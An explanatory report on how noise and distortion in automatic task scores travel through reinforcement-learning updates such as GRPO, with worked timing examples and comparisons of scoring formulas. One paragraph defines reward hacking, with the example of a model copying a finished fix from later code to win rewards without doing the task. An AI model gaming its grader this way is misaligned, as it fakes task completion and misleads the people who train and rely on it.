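# Noise in rewards from task scoring during reinforcement learning

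## How does a task score become a reward, and what counts as noise?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. AI developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to write from existing text. They began with mathematics and programming tasks, because a computer can check the answers. They have since added tasks that use spreadsheets, websites and office software, according to Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. The scoring is usually automatic.

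Automatic scores contain errors, as other measurements do. Some errors are random, so scoring the same attempt twice can give different numbers. Others come from the scoring method and recur every time. Both kinds end up in the reward, which is the training algorithm's only information about how good an attempt was. Run time is hard to use as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write fast programs. Simply adding run time to the reward raised the share of solutions that were both correct and fast enough for the top 30% of human submissions by only 0.6 percentage points. They attribute such failures to measurement noise, rewards that are too sparse, and instability in the training algorithm.

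### One training step

A task consists of an instruction and a grader, which scores the result. If the instruction is to fix a bug, the grader can be a suite of tests. If it is to build a table in a spreadsheet, the grader can compare the table with a reference solution. For work without a single right answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge.

Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 100 seconds, without changing its output. The model makes eight attempts, and attempts at the same task form a group. An attempt, which papers also call a rollout, a sample or a trajectory, runs from reading the instruction to submitting a rewritten program. The grader runs each rewritten program once and times it. The timer is right on average, but its readings have a standard deviation of 3% of the run time, so a program that really takes 90 seconds will be timed at between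 87 and 93 seconds in about seven runs out of ten.

A scoring formula then turns the seconds into one number, the reward. Here the formula is the fraction of time saved:

reward = (100 − measured seconds) / 100

A reading of 90 seconds gives a reward of 0.10. By itself that number means little, since 0.10 could be a triumph on one program and a poor result on another. The algorithm therefore compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

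advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, goes one step further and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A later variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), leaves the division out because it gives some tasks more weight than others.

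Here is one group of eight, with one timing each. In real training nobody would know the second column.

| Attempt | True run time (s) | Measured (s) | Reward | Advantage | Advantage, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 94 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.47 |
| 2 | 96 | 98 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.93 |
| 3 | 95 | 96 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 94 | 95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 92 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
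| 6 | 90 | 93 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| 7 | 85 | 84 | 0.16 | +0.06 | +0.70 |
| 8 | 70 | 70 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +2.34 |

Attempt 8 is so much faster than the others that it still ranks first with a 3% measurement error. The order of the slower attempts is partly luck. Attempt 1 is the slowest of the eight programs, but a favourable measurement puts it ahead of three faster ones.

The last step changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine what it writes. A language model gives every possible text some probability and writes by drawing from those probabilities. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights so that the average reward goes up. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, puts the idea simply: make actions that led to high reward more probable, and actions that led to low reward less so. For a group of eight attempts the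 basic calculation is

update = (1/8) × sum over attempts of [advantage × ∇ log p(attempt)]

where p(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the change of weights that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction and a negative one moves them the opposite way. With perfect timing, attempt 1 would have had an advantage of −0.08. It got −0.04, so the update discourages the worst program in the group half as strongly as it should.

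An attempt may run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models write in), but it usually gets one score at the end. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) explains that the algorithm then applies the same advantage to every token. If code is timed as fast by luck, every token in the attempt is therefore rewarded, including those in the code's comments.

Subtracting the group average from every reward does not change the direction of the expected update. The probabilities of all possible attempts sum to one, so the model cannot make all of them more probable at once. This means ∇ log p averages to zero over the model's own attempts, and subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The subtraction does reduce the random variation of the update from one step to the next. The group average is not quite a constant, because it includes the attempt's own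 reward, but Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only rescales the advantage. For example, attempt 8 scores 0.229 above the average of the other seven, which is 0.071, and seven eighths of 0.229 is the 0.20 in the table. The same factor of seven eighths applies to every attempt, so a slightly larger step size would cancel it.

### Why rewards differ

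Over a whole training run, rewards vary for reasons that have very different consequences. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, makes it possible to separate them. It states that the variance of a set of numbers sorted into classes equals the variance between the class averages plus the average variance inside the classes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses it to split benchmark scores into variation between questions and variation between a model's different answers to the same question. If the grader is itself erratic, its variation sits unseen inside the second of Wang's terms. Applying the law once more, this time to repeated scorings of each answer, brings it out. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the same double application for another purpose, separating the difficulty of test items from the effects of prompt wording and from run-to-run variation.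 For rewards the split is:

variance of rewards =
(1) variance between the average rewards of different tasks
(2) + variance between the expected scores of different attempts at the same task
(3) + variance between re-scorings of the same attempt

An attempt's expected score is the average score it would get if the grader scored it infinitely many times. If the timer is right on average and the score is simply the measured fraction of time saved, the expected score is the true fraction of time saved.

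Differences between tasks can be very large. A second program in the training set might have a careless loop that almost any rewrite removes, so that attempts save 60% of the running time on average, compared with 10% for the first program. If the two programs come up equally often, the gap between their averages alone adds a variance of 0.0625. This variance is unrelated to which attempts were good, and subtracting the group average removes it, because each attempt is then compared only with other attempts at the same program. Wang recommends comparing two models on identical questions for much the same reason, since a higher mark on a different exam may only mean that the exam was easier.

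Expected scores also vary within the group. In the table they range from 0.02 to 0.30, with a variance of about 0.0071. Training depends on this part of the variation because it is the only part that can distinguish a better attempt from a worse one.

The rest is grading noise, the random variation in the reward when the grader scores an unchanged attempt again. A 3% error on run times between 70 and 98 seconds is 2.1 to 2.9 seconds, or 0.021 to 0.029 in reward. The average variance is about 0.0007, roughly 9% of the variance within the group.

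The noise is less harmless than its small share of the total variance suggests, because that share depends almost entirely on attempt 8. Without that attempt, the variance of the expected scores among the other seven drops to about 0.0016, while the noise variance stays just under 0.0008. Noise then makes up about a third of the total, even though the timer is the same. Whether a grader is precise enough depends on how far apart the attempts' expected scores are, so a timer that is adequate for one group can be poor for another.

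Chambon and colleagues report real figures of this kind. Their grader times a program on a set of tests, ranks it on each test among human solutions to the same problem, and averages the ranks into a percentile. Repeated measurement moved these scores by about 3 percentile points, against an average gap of 47 points between strong and weak solutions. They reached that ratio after moving the timing to dedicated machines and choosing this ranking method from 17 candidates, partly for its stability. The 47-point gap also comes from a wide range of solutions. Eight attempts by one model at one stage of training may well score closer together, which would make 3 points of noise matter more.

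Graders differ in how much noise they add. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, lists reproducibility among the strengths of code-based graders and describes language-model graders as non-deterministic. This distinction is roughly right. A program that compares two strings returns the same verdict each time, so its grading noise is zero. But some code-based graders are noisy, such as those that measure running time, because their readings vary from run to run.

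### Grading noise and scoring distortion

The variance between expected scores is useful only as far as the expected score follows quality, and it may not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, distinguish the reward that the designer of a task intends from the reward that the grader emits. Putting that together with the idea of an expected score gives three terms for any single reward:

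reward = intended reward + scoring distortion + grading noise

Scoring distortion is the gap between the expected score and the intended reward, while grading noise is how far the score actually given differs from the expected score.

Distortion often comes from the scoring formula. In the running example, even with a perfect timer, rounding the time saved to the nearest tenth gives a program that takes 92 seconds the same reward as one that takes 90. A floor at zero gives a rewrite that slows the program to 130 seconds the same reward as one that changes nothing. Pass-or-fail graders can also distort rewards. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", which is a false fail. Gupta and Joshi also describe an audit of mathematics checkers that found false passes in one checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000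 or more.

That checker will accept the same wrong answer every time it is run, which makes its error systematic rather than random. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably in replicate measurements, and systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. According to its notes on these definitions, the reference point for random error is the average of infinitely many repeats, so random error can be estimated by repeating the measurement. The reference point for systematic error is a true value, or a trusted stand-in for one, which repetition can't provide.

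Suppose the grader times each program on a small input, and attempt 7 is fast on small inputs but slow on the large ones that users have. A hundred timings would reduce the uncertainty of the average from 3% to 0.3%, but they wouldn't reveal that the program is slow on large inputs. To find that out, someone has to try a larger input or read the code. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a 2026 analysis of variation in language-model scoring, makes the general point that repetition within one design shrinks the random components of the variation, while the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, shrinks only when one averages over different designs.

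Language-model judges have the same limit. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that averaging 16 gradings instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging K independent gradings divides the variance by K but leaves the bias unchanged, and the gains shrank as more gradings were added because the gradings shared mistakes on harder examples.

A distortion harms training when it differs between attempts in the same group. If the timer instead adds five seconds of start-up time to every program, all eight rewards and their average fall by 0.05, so the advantages do not change.

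Some distortions look like noise. Anthropic's guide describes a task that asked for a script without specifying where to save it, although the tests required a particular location. Some attempts will happen to use that location and others won't, so the results look random across attempts. But rerunning the tests on the same attempt gives the same verdict, so this is a distortion. The guide also warns that vague instructions to a language-model judge produce inconsistent judgments. This is grading noise if the judge's verdict changes when it scores the same attempt again.

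Much of the research separates random from systematic errors differently. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, among attempts that are equally right or wrong, it does not depend on the task or on what the model wrote, and systematic if it does. Gupta and Joshi adopt that definition. It usually agrees with the re-scoring test, but a judge that is consistent on short answers and erratic on long ones makes systematic errors by this definition, even though the errors change with each scoring. Conversely, some experiments on "random" error reverse the verdicts for a random selection of questions. If the selection stays fixed, re-scoring an attempt at one of those questions gives the same wrong verdict every time.

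In reward hacking, or gaming the grader, the model learns to exploit a loophole in the scoring and gets high rewards without doing the task, for instance by looking up the finished fix in a later version of the code. Distortion can create the loophole, but reward hacking is a change in what the model does, while noise and distortion are properties of how the grader scores.

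## How does noise in a score reach the model's weights?

A timing error on one program changes the advantages of all eight attempts, because each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group average. If one reward is too high by e, the group average rises by e/8. That attempt's advantage rises by 7e/8, and the other seven advantages each fall by e/8.

In the group from the previous section, the timer gave 94 seconds for attempt 1 instead of 98, an error of +0.04 in reward. On its own, this error lifts the attempt's advantage from −0.08 to −0.045 and lowers every other advantage by 0.005. Attempt 8 gets 0.195 instead of 0.20, although its own timing was exact. (The table shows −0.04 for attempt 1 because the errors on the other attempts happen to add up to −0.04.)

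To follow the error into the gradient, write s for ∇ log p(attempt) and s̄ for the average of s over the group. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a study of recommendation models, rearrange the update so that each reward appears only once:

update = (1/G) × sum over attempts of [reward × (s − s̄)]

An error e in one reward therefore adds (e/G) × (s − s̄) to the update, where G is the number of attempts in the group. For attempt 1, this pushes the model, relative to the rest of the group, towards the text of the slowest program.

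### Right on average, but more variable

Grading noise adds an error ε to each reward, and ε averages zero over re-scorings. Together, these errors add (1/G) × sum of [ε × (s − s̄)] to the undivided update. The s vectors are fixed once the model has written its attempts, so this added term also averages zero, and the undivided update stays correct on average. This holds even if the errors are large or differ in size, as long as they average zero for every attempt. Errors from scoring distortion don't meet that condition.

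The argument also requires that an attempt's reward not depend on the other attempts in its group. Some scoring formulas violate this, for example by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group average then changes what the model learns to do. In the correct gradient, an attempt's effect on the other attempts' rewards has a weight of +1, but in GRPO it has a weight of −1/(G−1). In groups of two, a bonus for being different disappears from the update entirely. The same concern would apply to a reward based on a program's rank within its group.

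Noise increases the variance of the update. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², they increase it by (σ²/G²) × the sum of ‖s − s̄‖², where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Doubling the size of the timer's errors quadruples this term.

Over many steps, the random parts of the updates partly cancel. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of training language-model agents, works out the extreme case in which every update is pure noise. The expected squared distance from the starting weights is then η²Tv, where η is the step size, T the number of steps and v the average squared length of an update. After 100 such steps, the weights are about ten step lengths from where they started, whereas 100 steps in one consistent direction would have moved them a hundred. A weak but consistent signal can therefore eventually move the weights further than the noise does, though the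 noise will also have moved them in the meantime.

### What division by the standard deviation does

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes noise matter more in some groups than in others. The examples below use the sample standard deviation, whose square is the sum of squared distances from the average divided by G−1. (The previous section's table divided by G.) It follows directly that

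sum of squared advantages = sum of (reward − average)² / standard deviation² = G − 1

for every group whose rewards are not all equal. The size of the differences between the rewards has dropped out.

Suppose eight equally good programs each run for 50 seconds, half the original time. A 3% timer error changes the measured time by 1.5 seconds and the reward by 0.015. The table compares one such group with a group from a pass-or-fail task in which four attempts succeed and four fail.

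| Attempt | Timed reward | Advantage | Divided | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | +0.026 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.94 |
| 2 | 0.512 | +0.012 | +0.80 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.94 |
| 3 | 0.507 | +0.007 | +0.46 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.94 |
| 4 | 0.501 | +0.001 | +0.07 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.94 |
| 5 | 0.497 | −0.003 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.491 | −0.009 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.94 |
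| 7 | 0.488 | −0.012 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.94 |
| 8 | 0.478 | −0.022 | −1.46 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.94 |

Before the advantages are divided by their group's standard deviation, a typical advantage in the timed group is about 35 times smaller than in the pass-or-fail group. After the division, the squared advantages sum to 7 in both groups, so timer error produces as strong a training signal as four successes and four failures.

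The resulting gradients can differ in length. If the successful attempts share something that the failures lack, their contributions add up, whereas contributions from luck point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The timed group has no signal, so whatever remains of its gradient after this cancelling is noise. Software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this barely reduces the noise. With the 0.0001 that Li, Jiang and colleagues use, the sum for the timed group falls from 7 to 6.9.

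An even starker case is a group in which seven rewards are equal and the eighth is a single step higher. Call the step δ. The average lies δ/8 above the seven, so the distances from it are 7δ/8 and −δ/8, and the sample standard deviation is δ/√8. Dividing gives

(7δ/8) / (δ/√8) = 2.47 for the one, and (−δ/8) / (δ/√8) = −0.35 for each of the seven.

The step cancels. A program that scores 0.51 against seven scores of 0.50 gets the same advantage as the only correct answer among eight.

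Li, Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem when they rewarded each recommended title with the share of human respondents who had named it. One vote out of 40 could then count as much as all 40. In one run with these rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Once they controlled list length, a different model trained normally on the same kind of reward, so they treat the amplification as a worst case.

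Pass-or-fail rewards limit the effect. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535, so the division can scale up one group's advantages relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) makes the same point for groups of up to 16, where the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.24. Tied groups, covered in a later section, have zero advantages with or without the division. For continuous scores such as run times, the standard deviation has no such lower limit.

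Most real groups contain both signal and noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) approximates the square of the divisor as the variance of true quality plus the variance of the noise. The squared advantages in a group have a fixed total, so more noise leaves less of that total for true quality. Among the seven slower programs of the previous section, noise made up about a third of the variance, so it makes up about a third of the squared advantages, and the real differences between programs are about 18% smaller than they would be with a perfect timer. The divided update is no longer right on average, because an error in one reward also changes the scale of the whole group.

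### A lower bound on the gradient error

Wang and colleagues put a floor under the damage. For the undivided gradient it is

E[‖ĝ − g‖²] ≥ (1/G) × σ² × E[‖s‖²]

On the left, g is the exact gradient for one task, averaged over all attempts the model could make, and ĝ is the estimate from G sampled attempts. E is an average over repetitions, so the left side is the mean squared error of the estimate. On the right, σ² is the variance of the grading noise, and E[‖s‖²] is the average squared length of ∇ log p(attempt), which measures how strongly a single attempt can move the weights.

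The proof splits the error from one attempt into a part due to which attempt the model happened to write and a part, ε × s, due to the grader. Because ε averages zero, the two parts are uncorrelated and their expected squares add. Dropping the first part leaves σ² × E[‖s‖²], and averaging over G independent attempts divides this by G. The true error is larger than this lower bound because, even with a perfect grader, it would still depend on which attempts the model happened to write.

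With the division, the floor becomes

E[‖ĝ − g‖²] ≥ (1/G) × (σ²/RV) × E[‖s‖²]

where ĝ and g now stand for the divided gradients and RV is the variance of the rewards within the task. RV includes the noise, so the fraction σ²/RV can never exceed 1. It is simply the share of the reward variance that comes from the grader. For the group in the previous section it is about 0.09. For the eight equal programs it is 1, while the corresponding factor without the division is σ² = 0.000225. The division thus raises the floor for that task more than 4,000-fold, or about 67-fold in terms of gradient length.

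Dividing a task's gradient by a fixed number scales signal and noise equally, so the ratio between them within a task stays the same. The harm arises when the algorithm adds up the gradients from a batch, meaning all the groups that it processes in one training step. A group of equally good programs would contribute little to the sum without the division, but with it the group contributes about as much as one with real differences, which increases the noise of the whole batch.

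The paper also derives an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, √G × √RV / σ, but it is too loose to show when the ratio is low. Because RV includes σ², the limit for groups of eight never falls below √8, or about 2.8, even when all eight programs are equal and the true ratio is zero. Noise averages out of g, so the same proof works with the variance of the expected scores in place of RV, and the resulting limit is zero when the programs are equal.

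Wang and colleagues found evidence for the general picture when they sorted training tasks into six classes by reward variance and measured the gradient from each. Tasks with higher variance produced larger gradients, but tasks with variance near zero still produced substantial gradients that carried almost no useful signal.

### Tests of training without the division

If the division amplifies noise, leaving it out should help most where scores are continuous and unreliable. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using 32 requests per step and eight answers to each. A reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, gave every answer a continuous score. One run used standard GRPO and another left out the division.

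Leaving out the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. In two further comparisons, using rewards that also gave credit for variety, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.3 and 3.5 points, while the Arena-Hard win rate rose by 6.6 points in one and fell by 0.9 in the other. In mathematics, where a program marked answers as right or wrong, the division made little difference.

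This pattern fits the theory, but it's weaker evidence about grading noise than it looks. In the theory, "noise" means any gap between the score and an answer's true quality. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so most of that gap is what this report calls scoring distortion. The division magnifies small differences whatever their origin, so the result is relevant to timers too. But a timer's errors change with every measurement and partly cancel over training, while a reward model's biases persist. The two settings also differ in task, since one is open-ended writing and the other is competition mathematics.

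*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with another continuous reward. Without the division, rewards rose faster and reached a higher peak. The paper multiplies the undivided advantages by a fixed factor of 6, so the runs did not differ simply in step size. To illustrate the problem, it gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which both become −1, 0 and +1 after the division.

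But a gain from removing the division doesn't prove that the grader was noisy, because the division can also hurt when noise is an unlikely cause. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, so a program can check solutions exactly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with an average accuracy of 0.60 with the division and 0.85 without it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.86 with the division and 0.84 without it.

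### Reasons to keep it

The division exists because tasks differ in scale. Suppose the best rewrite of one program saves 2% of its running time and the best rewrite of another saves 80%. Without the division, the second program dominates the update, even if finding the 2% took more skill. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) defends the division on the usual grounds that it evens out the size of advantages across tasks, lowers the variance of the gradient and makes training more stable. This works if the grader can reliably measure the 2% saving. With a 3% timer error it can't, and the division then scales up score differences that are mostly noise.

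*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific argument about pass-or-fail tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1−p). The paper proves, for a simplified model, that this variance limits how sharply the success rate curves as the weights change. When the variance is low, the curve is gentle and a longer step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the step in those cases.

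In the paper's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, training with the division scored about 3 percentage points higher on easier problems and 7 higher on harder ones after 300 steps, though the gap later narrowed. There was no clear difference with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. The proof assumes rewards of 0 or 1 with no grading noise, so a small variance means that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. For timed programs, a small variance can also mean that the attempts are equally good, and then there is nothing to gain from a longer step.

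The division matters little when all groups have a similar spread, because dividing by nearly the same number everywhere is much like changing the step size. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* compared training with and without the division on simulated movement tasks and found mean scores within 0.003 of each other in all but one setting. In two of the settings it examined, the standard deviations of most groups stayed within a factor of about three.

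### Dividing by the batch's standard deviation

A compromise is to subtract the group's average but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the batch

If the two groups in the table form one batch, the common divisor is 0.365. The advantages in the pass-or-fail group become ±1.37, while the largest in the timed group is 0.07. The 35-fold difference between the groups remains, and the overall size of the update still adjusts to the scale of the rewards.

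Li, Jiang and colleagues show that when the whole batch shares one divisor, a group's squared advantages are proportional to its share of the batch's reward variance. In a large batch, one group barely changes the divisor, so independent errors again leave the update nearly right on average. *SeeUPO* (2026) uses optimisation theory to reach a related conclusion, that a shared divisor preserves the method's convergence guarantee because it does not change which policy is optimal. Divisors that vary from task to task break that guarantee.

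Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend this combination in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, after experiments on mathematics with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On easy problems, however, nearly all rewards in the batch are alike, so even the batch's standard deviation becomes small, and they found that training was more stable without dividing by any standard deviation.

Other comparisons show smaller differences. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports no significant difference between group division, batch division and no division. Mistral chose batch division because group division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested a 2-billion-parameter model and found group division ahead by 0.69 percentage points in recall, the share of human suggestions that the model's list contained.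 The two were level at 4 and 9 billion parameters.

These comparisons come largely from tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, where the group's standard deviation can't vary much, so they are weak evidence about rewards based on timing. For timed programs, scaling by the batch's standard deviation should in theory work better whenever the scores in many groups differ only by measurement error. But it also gives little weight to tasks where the differences are small but real. How often that happens depends on the spread of the scores, which depends partly on the scoring formula.

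## How does the scoring formula change the size of the noise?

When the scoring formula converts seconds into a reward, it also converts the timer's error, so the same 3% timing error can become a reward error of 0.003 on one scale and 0.3 on another.

For small errors, the result depends on the formula's slope, which is the change in reward per second of run time:

noise in the reward ≈ size of the slope at the true run time × error in seconds

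This is first-order error propagation, which treats the formula as a straight line over the narrow range in which the readings fall. For example, suppose a program's true running time has dropped from 100 seconds to 50, and the formula rewards the speedup ratio, 100 / measured seconds. The slope at 50 seconds is −100/50², or −0.04 per second. A 3% error is 1.5 seconds, so the noise in the reward is 0.04 × 1.5 = 0.06. The exact ratio for a reading of 51.5 seconds is 1.942, which is 0.058 below the true ratio of 2, so the straight line is accurate enough here.

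### Four formulas for the same seconds

The table applies this rule to a program that takes 50 seconds, twice as fast as the original, and one that takes 10 seconds, ten times as fast. The last column uses a fixed error of 1.5 seconds instead of 3%. The percentile is the share of human reference solutions that are slower than the attempt. The percentile row uses 1,000 hypothetical references, with 400 spaced evenly between 45 and 55 seconds and 20 between 8 and 12 seconds.

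| Formula | Size of slope at t seconds | 2× speedup, 3% error | 10× speedup, 3% error | 10× speedup, 1.5 s error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup ratio, 100/t | 100/t² | 2 ± 0.06 | 10 ± 0.3 | 10 ± 1.5 |
| Logarithm of the speedup, ln(100/t) | 1/t | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 2.30 ± 0.03 | 2.30 ± 0.15 |
| Fraction of time saved, 1 − t/100 | 1/100 | 0.5 ± 0.015 | 0.9 ± 0.003 | 0.9 ± 0.015 |
| Percentile | share of references per second | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.99 ± 0.0015 | 0.99 ± 0.0075 |

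If timing errors are proportional to run time, the logarithm is equally noisy for every program. If they are a fixed number of seconds, the fraction of time saved is equally noisy for every program, while the ratio becomes very noisy for fast ones. The percentile is noisiest where many references have similar run times, because a small error then moves the attempt past many of them.

Measured run times contain both kinds of error. Chambon and colleagues model a measured time as the true time multiplied by (1 + a proportional error), plus a second error that comes from delays in starting and scheduling the program and does not grow with the run time. Fast programs can therefore have much larger relative errors than slow ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Accelerate Bench*, a benchmark in which coding agents speed up scientific software. Repeated timings of one heavily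 optimised program typically varied by 34%, compared with 3.5% for the original.

Errors that large also bias the ratio upward, because a reading that is too short raises it by more than one that is too long by the same amount lowers it. Averaged over many timings, the ratio is too high by roughly the square of the relative error, which is 0.09% for a 3% error but more than 10% for a 34% error. Programs with erratic run times therefore get a bonus that does not average out over training.

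### What the slope cannot change

The formula's slope scales real differences as much as it scales errors. Two programs that take 92 and 90 seconds differ by 0.024 as a ratio, 0.022 as a logarithm and 0.020 as time saved. The noise in each reward is about 0.033, 0.030 and 0.027, respectively. Each difference is a little under three quarters of the noise, so switching between these formulas doesn't make the two programs easier to tell apart.

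The formula changes how much one attempt's error affects the rest of the group. Suppose a group contains one 10× speedup and seven speedups of about 1.1×. If the reward is the speedup ratio, the fast program's reward has noise of 0.3, which shifts the group average by 0.3/8, or about 0.038. Relative to that average, all seven slow programs' rewards shift by the same amount, which is more than the noise of 0.033 in each of their own rewards. If the reward is time saved, the noise is only 0.003 for the fast program and 0.027 for each slow one.

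When all attempts in a group run at similar speeds, the choice of scoring formula hardly matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the formula's slope. Without that division, a steeper slope gives the whole group more weight in the batch.

Several projects that train models to write GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors, have had to choose a scoring formula. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) rewards the speedup ratio and cites the advantage that every attempt provides a training signal in proportion to its quality. If timing errors are proportional to run time, though, the noise in the reward also grows in proportion to the speedup. The paper limits this noise by taking the median of several timings. *CUDA Agent* (2026) compared a ratio with fixed rewards for reaching speed milestones. The ratio led to similar correctness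 but much smaller speedups, which the paper attributes to noisy run-time ratios. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise, because the milestones also removed the very large rewards that a ratio gives to exceptionally fast programs.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses a speed reward of 0.375 × (log₂ of the speedup)², capped at 1.5, which a 4× speedup reaches. A 3% timing error produces noise of about 0.03 at a 2× speedup, almost none near 1×, and none well above 4×. In those last two ranges, real progress also earns little or nothing. For example, a real 3% speedup over the baseline earns less than 0.001. The paper justifies the cap partly by noisy timings, but it found that the cap's exact value made little difference and that typical speedups in training stayed well below it.

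A formula can also be too steep to use. Some scores divide the time saved by the largest saving anyone has achieved on the task, so that every task has a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues tried this as an alternative score for their benchmark. On ICON, a model of the atmosphere, the best program saved only about 2.1% of the run time. Dividing by 0.021 makes the slope almost 48 times steeper, so a 3% timing error would become an error of 1.4 on that scale.

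### When the baseline has an error too

So far we have assumed that the original program takes exactly 100 seconds. A grader may instead time it again alongside each attempt, as Liu and colleagues do by alternating between the two programs. If a busy machine slows both programs equally, the slowdown cancels in the ratio of their times.

Independent errors add up, however. If the baseline's time and the program's time each have an error of 3%, their ratio has an error of √(3² + 3²) = 4.2%. A 2× speedup is then 2 ± 0.085 as a ratio, or 0.5 ± 0.021 as the fraction of time saved. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the combined error is 3% × √(2 − 2ρ), so timing the baseline again reduces the noise only if ρ is above one half. When Liu and colleagues judged finished programs two more times, the speedups typically varied by about 3%, including the errors in both times.

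An error in the baseline matters less if all attempts in a group share it. Suppose the baseline is measured as 103 seconds instead of 100 for all eight attempts. Every ratio and every advantage is then 3% too high, but the attempts keep the same order, and GRPO cancels the factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is the logarithm of the ratio, the error adds about 0.03 to every reward and disappears when the group average is subtracted. Timing the baseline separately for each attempt gives each reward its own error.

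A floor at zero prevents this cancellation. Liu and colleagues calculated from their benchmark's timing records that raising every baseline time by 1% would give positive rewards to 50 correct programs that had scored zero.

### Sums, gates and averages

Most rewards combine several measurements. If their errors are independent, each measurement in a weighted sum adds its variance times its squared weight to the variance of the reward. Suppose a correct program earns 1 point plus 0.1 × the fraction of time saved. For a 2× speedup, timer noise of 0.015 in that fraction adds noise of only 0.0015 to the reward, which looks negligible beside the 1 point for correctness.

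But if all eight attempts are correct, subtracting the group average removes that point, and only speed determines their order. If the programs are also equally fast, GRPO's division again enlarges the timing errors, turning errors of 0.0015 into advantages of typically about 1. Lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would barely help. If one attempt fails, the standard deviation is at least 0.35, so the timing errors become advantages of only about 0.004.

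The parts of a summed reward can also interact for reasons unrelated to noise. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to grade pairs of chatbot responses in 47 language varieties. The basic reward gave one point for each grade that matched the human one. When the reward also gave half a point for grades that were off by one, the model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred fell from 58.3% to 51.5%. Adding a further point for ranking the two responses correctly raised it to 60.0%. The human grades were fixed, so these changes did not come from grading noise.

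A gate multiplies one part of the score by another. For example, it can multiply time saved by 1 if the program is correct and by 0 if it is not. Wrong programs then get no credit for speed, but a correct program that fails the check by mistake loses its whole reward. If this happens 1% of the time to a correct program with a 2× speedup, it adds noise of 0.5 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.05, which is more than three times the timer's 0.015. If wrong programs score −1 instead of 0, each false fail lowers the reward by 1.5 and the noise rises to about 0.15.

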